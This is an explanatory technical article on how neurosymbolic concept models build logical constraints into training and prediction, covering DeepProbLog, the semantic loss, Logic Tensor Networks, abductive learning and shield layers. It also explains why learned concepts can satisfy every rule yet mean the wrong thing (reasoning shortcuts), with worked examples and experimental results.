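# Checking the concepts learned by neurosymbolic models against logical constraints, and what this offers interpretability

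## What a neurosymbolic concept model is and what there is to check

Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules. The label covers many designs. In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, Mättas, Järv and Tammet count a system as neurosymbolic only if it contains symbols with a defined meaning, such as logical rules or executable programs, and operations on those symbols constrain, check or otherwise take part in training or inference. This definition excludes a language model that only looks things up in a database.

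A neurosymbolic concept model reaches its answer in two steps. A neural network first turns an input, such as a photograph, into a few named properties, called concepts. Logical rules then derive the answer from the concepts. A person can read the concepts and the rules and follow how they lead to the answer. Because the rules are written in logic, a short program can also test whether the concepts and the answer obey them. This test only checks consistency with the rules, so a model can pass it with the wrong concepts.

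### The two parts

The standard example is adding two handwritten digits. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, use pairs of pictures from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, and the task is to predict their sum. An ordinary neural classifier could learn to map picture pairs directly to sums, but it could not use what people already know about addition. DeepProbLog is a programming language in which a neural network can supply the probabilities for a logic program. The programmer writes a rule that if the first picture shows one number and the second shows another, the answer is their sum. The network then only has to learn which digit each picture shows.

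Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the general form. The concept extractor is a neural network that takes an input $x$ and returns $p(c \mid x)$, a probability for every possible concept vector $c$. A concept vector is one complete assignment of values to all the concepts. For the digits it is a pair $(c_1, c_2)$, and there are 100 such pairs. The inference layer takes the concepts and returns a distribution over answers, $p(y \mid c; K)$. Here $K$, the knowledge, is a logical formula that ties concepts and answer together; for the digits it is simply $y = c_1 + c_2$. In the probabilistic version of the design the two parts combine as

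$$p(y \mid x; K) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c; K)\, p(c \mid x).$$

For the digits, the probability of the answer 9 is the total probability of the ten digit pairs that add up to 9. (Other designs replace probability with fuzzy logic, or use $K$ only as a penalty during training.) The inference layer never receives the picture, so everything it gets right or wrong about the input comes through the concepts.

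The other running example is about driving, and the stakes are easier to feel. It comes from BDD-OIA, a dataset of road scenes that *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) introduced, with four classes of action and 21 categories of explanation for them. Marconato and colleagues cut it down to three yes-or-no concepts (green light, red light, pedestrian) and one yes-or-no answer, whether the car may proceed. The knowledge is that the car must stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light:

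$$K = (c_{\text{ped}} \lor c_{\text{red}}) \Leftrightarrow \text{stop}.$$

Suppose that for some dashcam image the extractor returns a probability of 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light, and treats the three as independent. The car may go only if there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the model returns "stop" with probability 0.92. The green light does not occur in this $K$, so the extractor could get green lights wrong every time without changing an answer or breaking the rule.

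That calculation treats the concepts as independent, which is common practice. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) note in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* that designers usually build the extractor from separate classifiers, one per concept, so the probability of a whole concept vector is the product of the individual concept probabilities.

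### What it means to satisfy a formula

A set of values satisfies a formula if substituting them for the variables makes the formula true, and violates it otherwise. For the digits, the concepts $(7, 5)$ satisfy $K$ with the answer 12 and violate it with the answer 11. A concept model is consistent on an input when its predicted concepts and answer together satisfy $K$.

This test does not use the pictures, because $K$ has no term that refers to what they show. If the two pictures show an 8 and a 4, and the model reads them as 7 and 5 and answers 12, the prediction satisfies $K$ and the answer is correct, even though both concepts are wrong.

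The test's strictness also depends on how the formula is written. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) states the driving rule in one direction only: a pedestrian or a red light implies "stop". A car that stops at an empty junction for no reason satisfies this rule but breaks the two-way version above. Of the 16 possible combinations of three concepts and one answer, ten satisfy the one-way rule and eight satisfy the two-way rule, so a claim that a model is "100% consistent" is hard to interpret without seeing the formula.

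Whether an output satisfies $K$ depends on definite values, but the extractor returns probabilities. Suppose it gives each of two pictures a 0.6 chance of being a 1 and a 0.4 chance of being a 2. The most probable pair is (1, 1), at 0.36. But both (1, 2) and (2, 1) sum to 3, and each has probability 0.24, so the most probable answer is 3, at 0.48. A program that prints the most probable concepts next to the most probable answer will print 1, 1 and 3, which violates $K$ even though every step of the calculation followed the rule of addition. Marconato and colleagues point out that when the extractor is certain of a single concept vector, the four main designs they survey all return an answer that fits the rules.

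### Concept bottleneck models

The obvious comparison is the concept bottleneck model, which also predicts concepts first and then computes its answer from them alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built such models for two tasks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. One was grading the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was sorting photographs of birds into 200 species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

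A concept bottleneck model differs in its last part, which it learns from data. For the birds, this was a single linear layer, so the score of each species is a weighted sum of the concept values; for the x-rays, it was a small three-layer network. A user can read the linear weights to see which concepts counted most, but cannot catch the model breaking a rule, since it has none. If the extractor of a driving model with a linear last layer outputs that the same traffic light is both red and green, the layer will still compute a weighted sum and return an answer. With a $K$ that excludes this combination, the user could detect the contradiction.

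People can add rules to a concept bottleneck afterwards. *Factor Graph-based Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) describes a system that does roughly this. It checks the concepts and category that a bottleneck predicts against a separate set of logical rules, and flags the explanation as faulty if they don't fit. A logical check therefore requires a formula that somebody has to supply. The line between concept bottlenecks and neurosymbolic models is also blurry on the neurosymbolic side. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, describe both as a concept extractor followed by an inference layer. Supplying $K$ fixes that layer in advance, but some neurosymbolic models learn it from data instead.

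Koh and colleagues revived an older idea. By 2009, some models for recognising faces and animals already predicted attributes first and the answer second, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. The 2020 versions came close to standard networks on the birds and matched or slightly beat them on the x-rays. They also let users correct individual concepts, so a radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact can fix that one concept and see how the grade changes.

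Neurosymbolic concept learning has separate origins. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) describes a model trained on computer-generated scenes of simple objects, each paired with questions and answers. One module represents the objects, another translates the question into a small program ("filter the red things, then query the shape"), and a third executes the program. These programs are the rules, so the rules vary with the question and there is no single fixed $K$. The model had no labels for which objects were red or which were cubes, although its object detector was pre-trained on 4,000 images with boxes drawn around the objects. It still classified the objects' properties with about 99% accuracy.

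That result is good news for learning concepts without labels, but the questions helped a lot. The answer to "What is the shape of the red object?" is a concept, so a model trained on enough such questions gets something close to concept labels. Mao and colleagues found lower accuracy for spatial relations, which they attribute to the dataset having no direct questions about them. The answers in digit addition also don't identify the individual digits, since they give only the sum.

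### Why the concepts usually have no labels

Koh and colleagues trained on inputs with their answers and true concepts, whereas neurosymbolic models usually train on inputs and answers only. In the addition task, for example, Manhaeve and colleagues never train the digit classifier by itself. It improves only because reading the digits more accurately produces more accurate sums.

Concept labels are scarce mainly because they are expensive to produce. Labelling whether a car may proceed takes one judgement per image, but the full driving task in the benchmark suite has 20 interrelated concepts, each of which would have to be marked in every image. Where concept labels do exist, they tend to be for unsuitable tasks. The bird photographs, for example, come with attributes but, as Bortolotti and colleagues note in presenting the suite, without any prior knowledge to reason with. Machines can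 do some of the labelling. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a method in which a language model proposes the concepts and an image-and-text model scores how well each one matches a picture. Marconato and colleagues warn that such labels can be noisy, because large pre-trained models still mispredict some basic concepts.

The other reason is that $K$ is supposed to make labels unnecessary, as it would if the rule and the correct answer together determined the concepts. They do for a sum of 18, which can only come from two nines. But six pairs of digits add up to 5 and ten pairs add up to 9, and "stop" is compatible with six of the eight concept vectors in the small driving task. A single training example therefore often narrows down the concepts without determining them. Whether many examples together determine them depends on the rule and on which examples the training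 set contains.

A concept bottleneck model usually has concept labels but no rules, while a neurosymbolic concept model usually has rules but no concept labels, so checking the concepts means something different in each case.

### Four questions about the same concepts

One check is whether the prediction for a single input satisfies $K$. The checker substitutes the predicted values into the formula and evaluates it, which requires no labels or access to the network's internals. This is useful for models that apply the rules only as a penalty in training, since they can still break the rules afterwards. Models that apply the rules strictly when choosing an answer pass almost automatically. Marconato and colleagues point out that this guarantee holds regardless of which concepts the model has learned, so a pass is very weak evidence that it has learned the intended ones.

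One can check whether $K$ leaves only one possible meaning for the concepts. This check applies to the learning task, meaning the rule and the training examples, so it can be done before any model exists. In the driving rule, swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" leaves the formula unchanged, so the formula cannot determine which name goes with which thing in the world. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the check as a search for concept mappings that satisfy the constraints, where a concept mapping relates what is in the input to the value the model assigns to it. The paper proves that deciding whether the intended mapping is the only one is coNP-complete. Roughly, finding one other mapping is enough to show that the meaning is not fixed, and such a mapping is easy to verify once found, but no known method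 can quickly rule out all other mappings in every case.

Checking whether the learned concepts match what people mean by them requires comparing the model's concepts with the true ones. This normally takes a set of labelled examples, even if the model trained without any. Koh and colleagues therefore measure task accuracy, which is how often the answer is right, separately from concept accuracy, which is how often the concepts are right. On the bird photographs, their models got about 3% of the attributes wrong.

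A model can satisfy $K$ on every input and still fail this comparison. For example, a driving model might report a red light whenever there is a pedestrian, and a pedestrian whenever there is a red light. It would still stop and go when it should, and its concepts and answers would satisfy the rule each time. But if it stopped for a child on the crossing, its explanation would be a red light that is not there. Researchers call this kind of wrong concept mapping a reasoning shortcut. Neither answer accuracy nor the check against $K$ can reveal it. The shortcut becomes harmful when the rule changes. Marconato and colleagues imagine using the same extractor in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then drive on when there are pedestrians in the road, because the extractor reports them as red lights.

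Verification aims to prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a range, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. The basic difficulty, as *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out, is that the proof has to cover all inputs, and there are usually infinitely many. A typical property is robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the output. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) addresses robustness for models made of a concept network and a reasoning layer. A model can be robust even if its concepts are wrong.

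Other properties involve the concepts' meaning, for example that a vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road. A verifier has no definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, so in neurosymbolic verification a trained concept extractor provides one. If that extractor responds to red lights instead of pedestrians, the proof may still be valid, but it shows only that the vehicle stops at red lights.

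## How logical constraints are built into training and prediction

A designer can build a formula such as the driving rule into the calculation that turns concepts into an answer, the loss function that training minimises, or a final layer that corrects the model's outputs. This choice determines whether the trained model can still contradict the formula, and therefore whether a later consistency check can find any violations.

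The road image from the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, is enough to compare the methods. In training, the image also has a label. A "stop" label fits these concepts well, but if the label is "go", training should change the concepts because they fit it badly.

### Probabilistic logic layers

In DeepProbLog, the language from the digit example, logic computes the answer. Marconato and colleagues write the probability of an answer $y$ in models of this kind as

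$$p(y \mid x; K) = \frac{1}{Z_x} \sum_{c} \mathbb{1}\{(c, y) \models K\}\, p(c \mid x).$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the concept vector $c$ and the answer $y$ together satisfy $K$, and 0 otherwise. The layer therefore adds up the probabilities of all concept vectors that fit the answer. For the road image, the probabilities of the six vectors that fit "stop" add up to the earlier figure of $1 - 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.92$.

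The divisor $Z_x$ makes the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. It equals 1 here, because every concept vector fits exactly one answer, but it matters when $K$ excludes some vectors altogether. Suppose the designer adds the rule that a light cannot be red and green at once, and the extractor gives this image a green-light probability of 0.6. Red and green together then have a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The layer discards those vectors, which leaves 0.38 for vectors that fit "stop" and 0.08 for vectors that fit "go". $Z_x$ is the sum of these, 0.46, and dividing by it gives a $p(\text{stop})$ of 0.38 / 0.46, or about 0.83. An auditor would want to see $Z_x$ as well as the answer, because the answer looks fairly confident even though the extractor put more than half of its probability on an impossible scene.

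Training adjusts the extractor to maximise the average log-probability of the correct labels in the training set $\mathcal{D}$,

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x, y) \in \mathcal{D}} \log p(y \mid x; K),$$

while $K$ stays fixed. The logic program needs only the extractor's output probabilities and returns a derivative for each of them; ordinary backpropagation then adjusts the network's weights. For the road image, a small rise in the red-light probability raises $p(\text{stop})$ by 0.8 times as much, and a small rise in the pedestrian probability raises it by only 0.1 times as much. A "stop" label therefore mostly strengthens the concept that was already strong, even if the picture shows a pedestrian and no red light.

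Manhaeve and colleagues use a game with the same structure. A player wins if either of two coins lands heads or a ball drawn from an urn is red. A network has to learn to recognise heads from training examples that record only whether the player won. When the network assigns the two coins probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 of being heads, the derivatives of the winning probability with respect to these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.05, again a ratio of eight to one.

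### The semantic loss

A designer can also leave the network's architecture alone and add a penalty for breaking the rules. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define such a penalty for a formula $\alpha$ over yes-or-no variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$, where $p_i$ is the network's probability that $X_i$ is true:

$$L(\alpha, p) = -\log \sum_{v \text{ satisfies } \alpha}\ \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{v_i} (1 - p_i)^{1 - v_i},$$

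up to a constant factor. Here $v$ is an assignment of values to the variables, with $v_i = 1$ if it makes $X_i$ true and $v_i = 0$ if not, so each variable contributes either $p_i$ or $1 - p_i$ to the product. The sum is the probability of satisfying $\alpha$ when one draws each variable at random according to the network's prediction. If that is certain to succeed, the loss is zero, and it grows without limit as success becomes less likely.

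For a concept model, Marconato and colleagues insert the true label $y$ and sum over the concepts:

$$\mathrm{SL} = -\log \sum_{c} \mathbb{1}\{(c, y) \models K\}\, p(c \mid x).$$

This is the same sum as in the DeepProbLog layer. If the road image is labeled "stop", the loss is $-\ln 0.92$, about 0.08. If it is labeled "go", the loss is $-\ln 0.08$, about 2.53. Since $Z_x$ is 1 for the driving rule, these are also DeepProbLog's training losses for the image. Marconato and colleagues report that both methods produce an extractor that complies with $K$ when training reaches its optimum.

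With the semantic loss, the network has one output for the concepts and another that predicts the answer directly. Training minimises the average of $\ell + \mu\,\mathrm{SL}$, where $\ell$ is the usual loss for wrong labels, $\mathrm{SL}$ is the semantic loss and $\mu$ is a weight that the designer chooses. Nothing enforces the constraints after training, so the network can still return "red light" together with "go".

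Xu and colleagues derive their loss function from a list of requirements and prove that only this function and its multiples meet them all. One requirement is that a stricter logical formula never has a lower loss. It follows that logically equivalent formulas have the same loss, however they are written. The method needs formulas without variables that range over objects. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) contrasts this with DeepProbLog, which works in first-order logic, so a single rule with variables can define addition for any pair of pictures.

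A penalty of this kind can improve accuracy a lot even when the rule is very simple. Xu and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 100 labelled pictures and used the rest of the training pictures without labels. Their only rule was that each picture belongs to exactly one class, and accuracy rose from about 78% to 98%. The rule penalises the network for spreading its probability over several classes. It can't be used to determine which class is correct, but the 100 labels were enough to match the classes to the right digits. Digit addition is harder because its concepts have no labels at all.

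### Logic Tensor Networks

Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. The method dates from 2016, and Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2022), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, give its full form. A neural network supplies the degree of truth of each basic statement, and arithmetic operations take the place of "and", "or" and "not". "Not $a$" becomes $1 - a$. For the other connectives there are several options, and they disagree. With 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian", the three common versions of "or" give:

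| Operator for "or" | "Red light or pedestrian" | "Neither" |
|---|---|---|
| Product: $a + b - ab$ | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Maximum: $\max(a, b)$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Łukasiewicz: $\min(a + b, 1)$ | 1 | 0 |

The product version matches the probability from the logic layer because the two concepts are independent here and each occurs only once in the formula.

Training maximises the degree to which the predicted concepts and the true label satisfy $K$. Marconato and colleagues write the loss as

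$$1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x, y) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathcal{T}_K\big(p(C \mid x), \mathbb{1}\{Y = y\}\big),$$

where $\mathcal{T}_K$ is the formula after this translation into arithmetic. With the product operators, the loss for the road image is 0.08 if the label is "stop" and 0.92 if it is "go". The logarithm in the semantic loss punishes the bad case much harder, at 2.53, whereas the fuzzy loss can never exceed 1.

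The choice of operator also affects what the network can learn. With the maximum, only the larger input counts, so training on this image adjusts the red-light probability but not the pedestrian probability. The Łukasiewicz version is worse in this case because the sum 0.9 + 0.2 is above the cap of 1, so a small change in either input doesn't change the result. If the label is "go", $K$ is fully violated, with a truth degree of 0, but the derivative is also 0, so training can't use it to correct the prediction. Badreddine and colleagues use the product version, with small adjustments that keep its derivatives from vanishing at the extremes.

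Rules about many objects need a version of "for all" as well. Badreddine and colleagues use

$$1 - \left(\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - a_i)^p\right)^{1/p},$$

where $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the degrees to which the individual cases satisfy the rule and the designer chooses $p \geq 1$. Take four cases with degrees 1, 1, 1 and 0.2. With $p = 1$ the formula is a plain average and gives 0.8. With $p = 2$ it gives 0.6, and as $p$ grows the result falls towards 0.2, the worst case. A report that a model satisfies a rule "to degree 0.8" can therefore conceal a clear violation, and readers need to know $p$ to interpret it.

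A more basic problem is that equivalent formulas can get different scores. "Red light or pedestrian" is equivalent to "red light, or no red light but a pedestrian", but with the product operators the longer wording scores 0.9 + 0.02 − 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.902 instead of 0.92. The difference is small here, but Xu and colleagues ran into a serious one when they tried to express "exactly one class" in fuzzy logic to compare with their own method. One encoding scored 1 whatever the network predicted, and another stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither gave the network anything to learn from. Marconato and colleagues add that for some problems the highest fuzzy score does not correspond to any true-or-false solution of $K$.

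Probabilities don't have this defect. The semantic loss, as Xu and colleagues define it, adds up exact probabilities, so both wordings of the driving rule give 0.92. Takemura and Inoue (2026) nevertheless group it with the fuzzy methods in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*.

### Abductive learning

Abduction means reasoning backwards from an observation to something that would explain it. In abductive learning, the observation is the correct label, and the explanation is a concept vector from which the label follows. The training procedure first takes the extractor's most probable concept vector, $\bar{c}$. It then looks for the nearest vector that fits the true label,

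$$\hat{c} = \arg\min_{c'}\ d(\bar{c}, c') \quad \text{subject to} \quad (c', y) \models K,$$

and trains the extractor on $\hat{c}$ as if a person had labelled the image that way. The designer chooses the distance $d$, which could simply be the number of concepts that differ.

For the road image, $\bar{c}$ encodes a red light, no pedestrian and no green light. If the label is "stop", this vector already fits, so the procedure trains the extractor to be more confident in its prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. If the label is "go", the nearest fitting vector has no red light and leaves the other two concepts unchanged, so the procedure trains the extractor to predict no red light.

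Sometimes several vectors are equally near. If the extractor finds neither a red light nor a pedestrian and the label is "stop", adding either one resolves the contradiction with one change. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) splits the procedure into an abduction step, which collects all concept vectors compatible with the label, and a selection step, which picks the one most consistent with the network's current prediction. A wrong pick becomes a wrong training label, and later rounds can reinforce it. DeepProbLog avoids picking a single vector by spreading the credit over all compatible ones, although unevenly, as the derivatives of 0.8 and 0.1 show.

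Abductive learning has the advantage that its reasoning step does not have to be differentiable, so a designer can use an ordinary logic program without translating it into arithmetic. *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (2018) introduced the first version, which combined the network and the logic by trial-and-error search. *Bridging Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning by Abductive Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2019) then applied the method to pictures of handwritten equations in which the mathematical operation was unknown. The system learned to recognise the numbers and work out the operation at the same time, and what it learned carried over to longer equations. The method can therefore work when people can write down only part of $K$.

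### Hard constraint layers

Another approach is to leave a network's predictions unconstrained and then correct them. Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues, in *CCN+*, describe a framework that makes any neural network comply by design with a given set of requirements. According to Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, it adds a requirement layer on top of the network and modifies the loss so that the network learns from that layer.

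PiShield is a software package that makes such layers easy to add. The user writes the requirements in a text file, one per line, as logical clauses or linear inequalities. An inequality might require a patient's maximum haemoglobin to be at least as high as the minimum. The package then builds a "shield layer" that corrects the network's predictions to meet every requirement, whatever the input. The user can include this layer in training or add it afterwards, an option that also works for people who cannot retrain the model.

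*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) uses traffic lights as an example. The network has four outputs, for "traffic light", "red", "yellow" and "green", and the constraint file has four clauses. One requires a traffic light to have at least one of the colours, and each of the other three rules out one pair of colours for a traffic light. Because every clause applies only if there is a traffic light, a prediction of "red" and "green" with no traffic light satisfies all four. A shield built from this file would let that prediction through. The shield guarantees only what the clauses state, so someone has to notice that they omit this case.

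A correction can also satisfy $K$ and still be unsafe. If a driving model predicts a red light and "go", changing "go" to "stop" and removing the red light from the prediction both satisfy $K$, so requiring compliance alone does not favour the safe correction.

The layers don't seem to reduce accuracy. On ROAD-R, a set of road scenes with 243 logical requirements, Stoian and colleagues report that average precision rose from 0.288 to 0.303 when they included the shield layer in training. They found similar relative gains, around 5% to 7%, in predicting gene functions and generating artificial tables of data. Calling these improvements major, as they do, overstates them, but the layer would be worth having for the guarantee even if accuracy had stayed the same.

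### What holds after training

DeepProbLog applies $K$ every time it predicts. On both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, an answer has a probability of exactly zero if it fits none of the concept vectors that the extractor gives a nonzero probability. This guarantee covers only the answer, so a program that separately prints the most probable concepts can still show a contradiction, as in the earlier example of two pictures read as 1 and 1 with a sum of 3. To display a consistent explanation, the program has to pick the most probable concept vector among those that fit the answer.

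Abductive learning uses ordinary logic to deduce its answer from the predicted concepts. Marconato and colleagues list it, along with DeepProbLog, among the methods that never output an invalid prediction. CCN+ and PiShield also guarantee that predictions satisfy whatever requirements the user supplies.

The semantic loss does not guarantee that a model's outputs satisfy the constraint $K$. $K$ is not used after training, so the model satisfies it only as far as it has learned to. Even a model with zero semantic loss on the training data might violate $K$ on new inputs. Xu and colleagues trained a network to mark the shortest path between two points on a four-by-four grid with some connections missing, where the constraint required the marked connections to form a valid path. Without the semantic loss, the network got 86% of the individual connections right, but only 7% of its outputs on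 test data were valid paths. With it, 70% were valid. In a second task, ranking types of sushi by a person's preferences, the semantic loss raised the share of valid rankings from 3% to 55%.

Despite these large improvements, 30% and 45% of the outputs still violated the rule. Xu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult constraints and simple networks, so the figures don't indicate how often a modern driving model would break its rules, but they show why a consistency check is worth running on a model of this kind.

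Logic Tensor Networks lie in between. At test time, the model takes the most probable concept vector and selects the answer that satisfies $K$ to the highest degree. Because the concept values are now definite, the fuzzy operators agree with ordinary logic, so a predicted red light always leads to "stop". The model can still violate $K$ when the concept vector itself breaks a rule. In the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.9 for red and 0.6 for green, the most probable vector contains both colours. No answer can then make $K$ true, but the model still returns one. DeepProbLog would discard the impossible combination before computing its answer. Marconato and colleagues suggest using a fuzzy logic layer such as CCN+ to prevent this in Logic Tensor Networks.

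A penalty still has practical advantages. Prediction takes a single pass through the network, with no logic to evaluate, and after training the designer can delete the machinery that computed the penalty. A logic layer has to keep that machinery for prediction, and it can be large.

### The cost of the sum, and how circuits reduce it

With three concepts, the sum in DeepProbLog and the semantic loss has at most eight terms. Twenty yes-or-no concepts, about as many as the full driving task has, make 1,048,576 concept vectors, and training needs the sum for every image. Computing this sum is called weighted model counting, where a "model" is an assignment that satisfies the formula and its weight is its probability. The problem is #P-complete in general. The class #P consists of problems that involve counting solutions rather than deciding whether one exists. A fast method for any #P-complete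 problem would yield fast methods for the whole class, but nobody has found one.

Many useful formulas are much easier than the worst case because they have structure that a program can exploit. In the earlier example, "red light or pedestrian", adding 0.9 and 0.2 counts scenes with both hazards twice and gives 1.1, which cannot be a probability. The longer wording, "red light, or no red light but a pedestrian", has two alternatives that can never be true together, so their probabilities can be added: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92.

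Knowledge compilation rewrites a whole formula as a circuit of "and" and "or" gates with two properties. The inputs of an "or" gate are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can be added. The inputs of an "and" gate share no variables, so their probabilities can be multiplied, under the usual assumption that the concepts are independent. The program then replaces every "or" with addition and every "and" with multiplication, and feeds in the extractor's probabilities. One pass up the circuit gives the probability that the formula is true, and one pass down gives all the derivatives for training. Each pass takes time proportional to the size of the circuit.

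The saving can be enormous. Suppose a car must stop if any of 20 hazards is present. All but one of the 1,048,576 concept vectors fit "stop". The compiled version checks the first hazard, then the second in case the first is absent, and so on:

$$p_1 + (1 - p_1)\big(p_2 + (1 - p_2)(p_3 + \dots)\big).$$

Apart from the subtractions, that takes 19 additions and 19 multiplications.

DeepProbLog processes each query in four steps. It collects the parts of the program relevant to the query and fills in their variables, turns the result into a formula without variables, compiles that formula into a circuit, and evaluates the circuit from the bottom up. During the first step, it runs the neural network whenever it reaches a predicate that depends on an image. With the semantic loss, the designer can compile a fixed constraint once and reuse the circuit throughout training.

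Xu and colleagues note that compilation is efficient for formulas whose variables interact only in limited ways, but that exact compilation is intractable in theory for some other constraints. One alternative is to approximate. Sinha and colleagues explain that Scallop, a language similar to DeepProbLog, is faster because it can keep only the most probable results, while DeepProbLog searches exhaustively.

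Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning avoid the sum. Logic Tensor Networks evaluate a fuzzy formula once, as written, and abductive learning needs only one good concept vector. Marconato and colleagues warn that both methods are more likely to get stuck in local minima, where no small change improves the loss even though a much better solution exists elsewhere.

### Which methods are still in use

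Most of these methods are old for machine learning, but researchers in 2026 still measure new work against them. Marconato and colleagues organise their August 2026 overview around the designs studied most in research on reasoning shortcuts, which are the semantic loss, Logic Tensor Networks, abductive learning, and DeepProbLog and its relatives. Bortolotti and colleagues chose DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks as the two representative models for their 2026 experiments with sets of predictions. Takemura and Inoue also treat DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and the semantic loss as the established approaches. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) applies Logic Tensor Networks, with the same "for all" formula, to business processes such as loan applications.

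Newer software mostly makes existing methods faster or easier to combine. DeepLog, which Sinha and colleagues describe, runs the compiled circuits on graphics processors and lets a designer put the same formula either into the model's architecture or into its loss function. Two DeepLog models can therefore be built with the same formula even though only the one with the formula in its architecture is guaranteed to satisfy it.

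## Why concepts can satisfy every constraint and still mean the wrong thing

A logic layer can guarantee that a model's answers never contradict the rules in $K$, but those rules don't tie the word "pedestrian" to people in the road. A network trained only on answers can therefore learn to attach the word to something else and still get the answers right.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a distribution over concepts that makes the training answers as probable as the model can make them, but does not match the true concepts. This definition excludes ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a blurry digit in an addition task. That mistake usually makes the sum wrong too, so more data or longer training can correct it. Training does not remove a shortcut, because the shortcut does not increase the training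 loss.

Shortcuts can arise through vacuous satisfaction or through remapping. In vacuous satisfaction, the model makes the "if" part of a rule false and so never has to learn the "then" part. In remapping, concepts swap places or merge while the answers stay correct.

### Obeying a rule by never triggering it

In logic, "if P then Q" counts as true whenever P is false. A model that never predicts a pedestrian or a red light therefore satisfies the one-way driving rule whatever the car does.

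Takemura and Inoue tested how often this happens in a July 2026 experiment, building on a 2022 paper by Zenan Li and colleagues that identified the problem. They trained digit classifiers on MNIST but withheld every label for the digit 6. Instead, they gave the classifiers a rule that a picture is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when rotated 180 degrees. Each of the 10,000 training examples combined a labelled picture of some other digit, an unlabelled picture of a 6, and the same 6 upside down. All methods used the same small image network.

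A network can satisfy the rule by recognising the 6, or by not classifying the upside-down picture as a 9. Takemura and Inoue measured both on test pictures of sixes, averaging over ten runs. They compared the methods from the previous section and a few others. DeepStochLog is related to DeepProbLog and uses probabilistic grammars, NeurASP connects a network to a logic solver, and the variational method is Li and colleagues' remedy for such shortcuts. Takemura and Inoue's own matrix method represents the logic program as matrices so that derivatives can pass through it during training.

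| Method | Upside-down 6 not read as 9 | 6 recognised | Accuracy on all digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without the rule | 33.0% | 0.0% | 88.4% |
| Semantic loss | 100.0% | 0.0% | 76.1% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 99.6% | 7.8% | 60.5% |
| NeurASP | 98.8% | 0.0% | 87.6% |
| Variational method | 96.9% | 0.0% | 83.5% |
| DeepProbLog | 93.7% | 0.0% | 87.2% |
| Matrix method | 77.7% | 92.3% | 96.7% |
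| DeepStochLog | 35.0% | 97.7% | 97.0% |

An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, so a low figure in the first column is a good sign if the network also recognises sixes. Without the rule, the network read two thirds of the upside-down sixes as nines. The rule was meant to teach it a new digit, but with the semantic loss the network lost this correct reading entirely and still did not recognise a single 6.

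A consistency check would miss this. The rule holds whenever at least one of its two parts does, so the semantic loss scores 100%. DeepStochLog is only certain to score at least 97.7%, and the matrix method at least 92.3%. An auditor who ranked the models by consistency could put one that recognises no sixes above the two that learned them. Overall accuracy would give little warning either, since only about a tenth of the test pictures are sixes.

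The arithmetic of training helps to explain why the easy way out is so attractive. Let $a$ be the probability that the network reads the upside-down picture as a 9, and $b$ the probability that it reads the upright one as a 6. If the two readings are independent, the rule holds with probability

$$1 - a(1 - b).$$

The labelled pictures include no sixes, so training on them drives $b$ towards zero. Suppose $a$ is 0.7 and $b$ is 0.01. A small reduction in $a$ then raises the probability of satisfying the rule by 0.99 times the reduction, and a small increase in $b$ raises it by 0.7 times the increase. But training changes $a$ and $b$ by adjusting scores, which the network's last step converts into probabilities. A small change in a score moves its probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)$ times as much, which is 0.21 for $a$ and only about 0.01 for $b$. Together, these factors make the pressure to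 suppress the 9 about thirty times stronger than the pressure to learn the 6. The pressure to learn the 6 also weakens as $a$ falls.

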